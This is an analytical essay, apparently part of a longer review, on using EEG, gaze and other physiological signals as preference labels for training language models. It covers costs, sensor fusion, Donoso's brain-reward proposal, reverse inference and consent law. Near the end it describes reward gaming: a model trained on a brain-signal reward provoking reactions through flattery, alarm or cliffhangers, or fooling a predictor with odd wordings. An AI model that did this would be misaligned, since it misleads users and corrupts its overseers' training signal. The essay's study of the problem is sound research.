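During the 30-minute calibration period, the participant presses a button about 138 times, and these presses supply more information about their preferences than the following hour of EEG. Counting the presses as labels lowers the average cost of the EEG session to about $1.41 per label, but the cheapest way to improve the session would be to drop the EEG and collect only button presses.

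### When a decoded label is worth buying

The price matters less when people can't press a button. Some people with ALS are unable to, and a surgeon or driver may need both hands for something else. Events can also come too quickly for button presses. At one move every 1.5 seconds, as in the maze experiment by Xu and colleagues, an hour of EEG gives 2,400 labels instead of 300, and the price falls to about 44 cents with the other assumptions unchanged. The online workers in that experiment struggled to judge moves at this speed, so button presses are also less accurate.

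A decoder could also pay off if people already wore the sensor and rarely gave ratings. Take someone who reads 100 chatbot answers and rates two of them. A decoder with a 40 per cent error rate would turn the 100 reactions into the equivalent of

100 × (1 − 0.8)² = 4

correct labels, twice as many as the ratings. The two sources are equal at an accuracy of about 57 per cent. This only works if the decoder needs no staff and almost no calibration, and if its errors are random.

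The remaining reason to record a signal is that it may add information to the click. Suppose an annotator's clicks have an error rate of 5 per cent on 80 per cent of pairs and 40 per cent on the rest, which the annotator was unsure about. If a developer treats all clicks alike, 1,000 of them are worth 578 correct labels. A sensor that perfectly identified the doubtful clicks would let the developer give them less weight, raising the total to 656, a gain of 14 per cent. If a click costs nine cents, the sensor is therefore worth a little over one cent per pair. Webcam gaze tracking might cost that little, but an EEG session would cost more.

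### Combining sensors

Adding a second sensor is another way to reduce errors. In early fusion, developers put the features from all the sensors into one decoder. In late fusion, they train a decoder for each sensor and combine the results. If both options are equally likely beforehand and the sensors' errors are unrelated, the rule for combining is to multiply the odds:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] × [p₂/(1 − p₂)].

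For example, if an EEG decoder gives a 0.70 probability that the reader prefers B and a gaze decoder gives 0.65, the combined odds are 2.33 × 1.86 = 4.33, or a probability of 0.81.

Early fusion can detect combinations that late fusion misses. A long look at the word "bleach" might mean interest if the EEG is calm, but an objection if it comes with an error response. A separate gaze decoder would have to reduce the long look to a single probability without using the EEG. But early fusion requires the decoder to learn more features from the same number of examples, and the recordings from all the sensors must be aligned in time. With late fusion, the system can keep working if the eye tracker loses the eye, and developers can train each decoder on a different dataset.

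Neither method helps much if the sensors make the same mistakes. Suppose that two decoders are each right 70 per cent of the time and that their errors follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. If d is the signal-to-noise ratio of one decoder, the best combination has a ratio of

d√(2/(1 + ρ)).

The combined accuracy is 77 per cent if the errors are unrelated, 73 per cent if their correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and 70.5 per cent if it is 0.9. An increase from 70 to 77 per cent cuts the number of labels needed by almost half. An eye tracker that adds $40 to the $160 hourly cost of the EEG session easily pays for itself when the errors are unrelated, roughly breaks even at a correlation of 0.5, and loses money at 0.9.

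Different sensors' errors are quite likely to be highly correlated. Eye movements add voltages to the EEG, so an EEG decoder and a gaze decoder may partly use the same signal. Pupil size and skin conductance both rise with arousal, so decoders based on either would mislabel a funny answer as alarming. Before buying a second sensor, a developer should check whether it tends to be right on the trials where the first is wrong.

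### A driving experiment from 2017

*Towards personalized human AI interaction* (Shih, Jangraw and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to train an agent on combined signals. A simulated car learned to slow down near objects that interested its passenger. The signals came from an earlier experiment in which people rode through virtual streets and counted objects of one category, such as grand pianos.

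The decoder combined EEG, pupil size and viewing time. It split the EEG from 0.1 to 1 second after the person looked at an object into nine parts and used weights from Fisher's linear discriminant to calculate a score for each. Pupil size over three seconds gave six more scores, and viewing time gave one. A second classifier weighted and combined all 16 scores. This approach is between early and late fusion because each score summarizes part of the signal before the classifier combines the scores.

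People saw only some of the objects, so the researchers used a graph to extend the decoded labels to the rest. Each object was a point, and the connection between two objects was stronger if they looked more alike. The program first removed decoded targets that did not resemble the others and replaced them with objects that did. It then spread the labels along the connections. In a simple version of this, an unseen object's score is

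fᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ,

where yⱼ is +1 for a decoded target and −1 for anything else, and wᵢⱼ is the similarity. An unseen piano with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two decoded pianos and 0.1 to a decoded car that was not a target gets a score of 0.89. In this way a few decoded reactions can label many objects, which lowers the cost of each label, and similar objects can correct each other's errors.

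The virtual car earned 1 point at each step for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind another car, and lost 10 if it left that range. It also gained 3 points near an object labelled as a target and lost 1 near any other object. For eight of the ten people, the car learned to keep targets in view longer, and the average increase across the group was about 20 per cent. With random labels, it treated all objects about the same.

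The error rates explain the two failures. For one of these participants, the system correctly labelled 98 per cent of targets but also labelled 95 per cent of other objects as targets. The average reward was therefore 2.93 near a target and 2.80 near other objects, which gave the car little incentive to distinguish them. For a typical successful participant, with rates of 83 and 1 per cent, the averages were 2.34 and −0.95.

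The test was easier than real driving in two ways. First, the labelling errors were random. Each time the car approached an object, Shih and colleagues used a person's error rates to decide at random whether the reward was right or wrong, because training on live reactions would have taken many hours in the simulator. Random errors average out, but a real system that mislabelled a particular piano would mislabel it every time. Second, the car's map showed the true targets and the other objects in different shades, so the car only had to learn which shade to slow down for.

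The participants also had not chosen the targets, so someone told to count pianos may not like them. The graph works well for a category like pianos, whose members look alike, but preferences often depend on small differences. Two answers about cleaning a wool carpet may be nearly identical except that one recommends bleach and the other cold water. A graph based on overall similarity would connect them strongly, and if the decoder correctly detected dislike of the first, the graph could spread that label to the second.

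## Whether the decoded reaction is the person's preference

A perfect decoder would still only reproduce the kind of label it was trained on. Sometimes that label is only a proxy for preference, like the sentiment classes in Harada and Oseki's EEG study or the actions of a near-optimal program that Santaniello and colleagues used with fNIRS. When the labels are the person's own ratings, asking for more ratings is usually easier than recording signals. A recording would be much more useful if it contained information about the person's preference that the rating leaves out.

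### The argument for brain data

Donoso argues that brain activity contains information about a person's preferences that their actions don't show. He writes A(t) for a person's observable actions over time, such as speaking or clicking, and B(t) for the activity in their brain. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so he treats A(t) as a projection of B(t) that loses some of its detail. For example, two annotators who click on the same answer leave the same record, even if one is delighted with it and the other nearly chose a different one. A brain recording, B\*(t), only approximates B(t), but Donoso hypothesises that it includes some of what the click loses, such as hesitation, effort and motives.

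The premise is reasonable for the brain state B(t), which must contain whatever led to the click, but the recording B\*(t) may contain very little of it. In the Kickstarter experiment, adding measured brain activity to people's ratings did not improve predictions of their own funding decisions.

Donoso's main proposal for preference training is "reinforcement learning from human brain" (RLHB). The language model learns to maximise

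J = E[r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))],

where E is the average over questions x and the model's answers y. The reward model r learns from clicks as usual, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. The new term, B(x, y), is a number that represents activity in a brain region associated with value as someone reads the answer, and α sets its weight. During training the language model writes far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so a second model would usually have to predict B. If it predicts B from the text alone, the result is the same for every reader, as with synthetic gaze.

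Donoso also suggests giving more weight to ratings that come with a brain signal of confidence, penalising answers that provoke negative feelings, and training the reward model to predict the brain signal alongside the rating.

The paper is theoretical, and Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a Lausanne company that could benefit if developers adopted the idea. He expects EEG to add only slightly to the cost of a rating session, but the University of Georgia charges $105 an hour for EEG, more than five times the pay of a rater earning $20 an hour. He cites Zhang and colleagues' image system as possible experimental support. Its decoder learned from participants' satisfaction ratings, so its accuracy shows only that EEG contains part of what people report.

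### Looking for more than the rating

Suppose an annotator presses the wrong button at random one time in ten. With enough examples, a decoder can still learn which reaction goes with which preference, because correct presses far outnumber wrong ones. Its labels could even be more accurate than the individual presses. But testing the decoder against those presses could not show this, because a decoder that identified the true preference every time would agree with only 90 per cent of them.

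An annotator's politeness does more damage than random labeling mistakes. If the annotator approves every answer that seems to have taken effort, including disappointing ones, the training data pair a disappointed reaction with the label "approve". The decoder learns that pairing, and a decoder that reported the disappointment would score lower against those labels.

Evidence of extra information therefore has to come from outside the original ratings. Developers could ask people to judge the same answers again a month later, after they have tried the advice, and check whether

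P(later judgement | rating, text, signal)

predicts the new judgements better than

P(later judgement | rating, text).

Suppose people change 100 of their 1,000 ratings, and the decoder had contradicted 200 of the original ones. If its disagreements were unrelated to the changes, about 20 of the changed ratings would be among those 200. If 50 were, a rating the decoder contradicted would be four times as likely to change as one it agreed with. But the decoder might only have detected hesitation, so the developer should also check whether response times, or asking people how sure they are, would predict the changes just as well.

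Zhang and colleagues dropped the trials in which a person's two ratings of an image disagreed, but those trials would be among the most useful for this kind of test.

The closest existing evidence concerns other people's behaviour. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, review more than 50 fMRI studies of consumers. In one, people's ratings of how much they liked songs did not predict how well the songs sold, but activity in their ventral striatum correlated with sales. As in the crowdfunding experiments, the brain signal contained information that the ratings lacked, but it was about the market rather than the person in the scanner.

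It is also unclear which rating should serve as the standard. Ariely and Berns note in *Neuromarketing* that different ways of eliciting a preference often give different estimates of it. If someone chooses answer B over answer A but scores A higher when rating them separately, any preference a decoder infers between the two will contradict one of these responses.

### From an active region to a valued answer

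Developers could avoid the errors in ratings by using earlier neuroscience to interpret the signal. In many studies, activity in the ventral striatum rises with value, so developers would reward answers that raise this activity. Inferring that a person valued something because this region was active is called reverse inference.

Russell Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* described an "epidemic" of inferring mental processes from brain activity. In one of its examples, researchers found more activity in the striatum of rats when pups suckled than when the rats received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. That conclusion would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

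Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reader values an answer, given that a brain region responded to it. Suppose the region responds to 60 per cent of the answers the reader values and 20 per cent of the others, and the reader values half of all answers. When the region responds, there is a 75 per cent chance that the reader values the answer. If the region responded to 50 per cent of the other answers, perhaps because it also reacts to surprises, the chance would be only about 55 per cent.

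Poldrack estimated these quantities for a well-known case, the inference of language use from activity in Broca's area, at the left front of the brain. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19.1 per cent) and in 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5 per cent). If language use is 50 per cent likely beforehand, activity in the region raises the probability to 69 per cent. The ratio of the two rates, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.3, which by convention is weak evidence. It rose to 4.5 when he shrank the region from a 20 mm cube to a 4 mm cube, and fell to 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. The coarse spatial resolution of fNIRS would therefore be a disadvantage.

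Researchers have traced the early dip in the EEG error response to the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity is similarly ambiguous. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, many researchers took activity there as a sign of mental conflict until others showed that effort also activates the region. An annotator who works hard to follow a correct proof might produce some of the same activity as one who objects to it.

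The psychologist Florian Hutzler replied that reverse inference works much better within a single task, because researchers can estimate how selective a region is for that task. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) agreed with the analysis but objected that researchers rarely use the method this way, since most apply it to tasks where they don't know what to expect. He added that he had never called all reverse inference worthless. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes a related remedy, which is to train decoders on many studies together so that they learn which patterns distinguish one mental process from others.

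A preference decoder can meet Hutzler's condition if developers calibrate it on the same kind of answers that it will later judge. This calibration requires labels, which are normally ratings, and a brain signal calibrated against ratings inherits their systematic errors. If RLHB developers instead rely on what a brain region did in other experiments, they may reward answers for something other than value. Testing the signal against later judgements would help in both cases.

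### Wanting, liking and considered judgement

Even if a signal responded only to value, we would still need to know what kind of value it measures. Suppose the reader has already poured bleach on the wool carpet and asks the chatbot how to restore it. Answer C correctly explains that the damage is permanent and suggests patching the carpet. Answer D recommends a $40 spray that will not work. D is more pleasant to read and makes the reader want the spray. C is disappointing, but it's the answer the reader would endorse if they knew the facts.

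Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, distinguish "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. They argue that the brain chemical dopamine drives wanting but not liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum never ate voluntarily, but still made the normal facial expressions of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more. Parkinson's patients who lack dopamine give normal ratings to milkshakes even when they are apathetic about rewards.

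A person can also want something without being aware of it. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and delivered only salt water, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often. A click on a chatbot answer may likewise reflect a momentary pull rather than a considered judgement, so brain signals are not the only labels with this problem.

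The distinction matters most for signals from the nucleus accumbens, which receives much of this dopamine. fMRI measures blood flow, not dopamine, so activity there doesn't prove that someone wants anything. But in one study that Cao and Reimann review, the region's response to images and other reminders of food predicted how much snack food women later ate, but not how hungry they said they were. A language model trained on such a signal might learn to write answers that people can't stop reading. Liking may be harder to record. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the circuits that generate it as small and fragile compared with those for wanting.

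Not everyone accepts a sharp division between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that the same reward goal explains both the effort to get something and the emotion on receiving it, and calls the dissociation "apparent". *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that wanting and liking normally rise and fall together, with addiction as the clearest exception. For most answers about carpets, signals of wanting and liking would probably agree.

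Whichever theory is right, the reader's considered judgement can differ from their immediate reaction, because it depends on facts and goals they may not have in mind at that moment. The reader can click on C while feeling worse about it than about D. A decoder that measures pleasure would rank D higher, and one trained to detect errors might misclassify the disappointment as a sign that C was wrong.

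### Reactions people can't control

Donoso sees an advantage in neural data because some of the brain's valuation processes are automatic, which gives the data a degree of objectivity and immediacy. An annotator may approve an answer to please the company, give the rating that most others seem to give, or click at random to finish sooner. Annotators have much less control over their brain activity or sweat glands than over the ratings they give.

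An experiment in Cao and Reimann's review seems to support this. When people learned how popular a song was, some changed their rating to match. Their brain activity suggested that the mismatch with others' opinion made them anxious, and that they did not like the song any more or less than before. A reward model trained on the changed ratings would have learned conformity. However, the researchers inferred the anxiety partly from activity in the anterior insula, and that step is itself a reverse inference.

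Automatic reactions also depend on context. In another study, raising the stated price of a wine increased both its reported pleasantness and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to pleasant experiences. Using the brain recordings instead of the ratings would not have removed the effect of the price. Similarly, an answer's confident tone or neat layout could influence the reader's brain activity as well as their rating.

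The main objection to involuntary signals is that they bypass the person's ability to overrule a reaction. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may respond strongly to an answer about betting odds and still want the chatbot to change the subject. An annotator may laugh at a cruel joke and then reject it. Treating the reaction as the truth and the rating as a distortion would discard the part of the response that the person chose to give.

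A disagreement between the decoded reaction and the person's stated answer could mean politeness or self-control, which can't be distinguished from the signal alone. A system could use the disagreement as a reason to ask again, perhaps anonymously or after a delay. The person would still decide what counts as their preference, and the decoder would only help choose the questions.

### Training a model to provoke the reaction

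A decoder's errors matter more once a language model trains against it, even if the decoder works well on existing answers. Suppose the decoder's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with what readers value, and its errors are random and normally distributed. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its true value will be only about 1.25 standard deviations above average, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

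A systematic error can make the answers worse. In RLHB, the policy that maximises J gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp([r(x, y) + αB(x, y)]/β).

Suppose that the original model gives the honest answer about the ruined carpet, C, 90 per cent of the time and the useless spray, D, 10 per cent of the time. The reward model gives C a slightly higher score, 1 compared with 0.5 for D. The brain signal is −1 for C, which disappoints people, and +1 for D. With β = 0.5, training without the brain signal would reduce D's share to about 4 per cent, while adding the signal with α = 1 would raise it to 69 per cent.

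The language model can raise the decoder's score by provoking a real reaction, for example with flattery, alarming claims or a promise that the next paragraph contains the solution. If a second model predicts the reaction, the language model may also find odd wordings that score highly with the predictor but don't produce the reaction in people. New recordings of people's reactions would expose these wordings, and developers could use the recordings to correct the predictor. Recordings would not reveal a problem with flattery or the other tactics, because people really do react to them, so developers would also need later judgements or some other measure of whether the answer helped.

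Training also undermines the calibration that Hutzler's defence of reverse inference depends on. If the model learns to write poor answers that trigger a region's response as often as valued answers do, the response is no longer evidence that the person values the answer.

McDuff and Kapoor's barely moving car and the overcautious robot arm trained with EEG were milder versions of this problem, because neither machine was making a person react during training. A chatbot connected to a user's wristband could provoke reactions thousands of times.

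### Consent

When an annotator clicks on B, the developer learns only that choice, but a recording of the annotator's brain or body may reveal many other things, including how tired they are, how hard they are working and possibly signs of illness. In the *LaBraM at Scale* tests, the encoder that helped to detect error responses also helped to screen clinical EEG recordings. An employer could use recordings from a rating job to check whether annotators were paying attention. A wristband worn at home would also record signals from the rest of their day.

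Donoso writes that training on brain data would almost certainly require stronger informed consent and clearer rules on privacy, security and ownership. He describes brain data as an automatic, unfiltered product of cognition that could predict voluntary actions, and therefore calls for strong protection of freedom of thought. But he also counts it as an advantage that future discoveries could reveal new signals in old recordings. This makes informed consent harder, because nobody can tell annotators what their recordings will later reveal.

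People can't choose whether to react to something they have already read, the way they can choose to skip a question. They can take the sensor off, though this is less of a choice if their pay depends on wearing it. Wei and colleagues' chatbot used people's heart rate and pupil size before those people knew they were being monitored, which shows how easily a system can collect such reactions unnoticed. Withdrawing later is also difficult, because deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

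A developer could reduce these risks by decoding the signal on the annotator's own device and keeping only the label. However, nobody could then use the recording to check a doubtful label or improve the decoder. Keeping the recordings for a short, fixed period would be a compromise.

Some laws already cover parts of this. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble lists satisfaction as one of these emotions, so a decoder that labels an employed annotator "satisfied" could fall under the ban. It is less clear whether "noticed an error" counts as an emotion. In the United States, Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to protect neural data as sensitive information. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November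 2025. Lawmakers are still revising the rules in this area, so a developer would have to check the versions in force wherever the annotators work.
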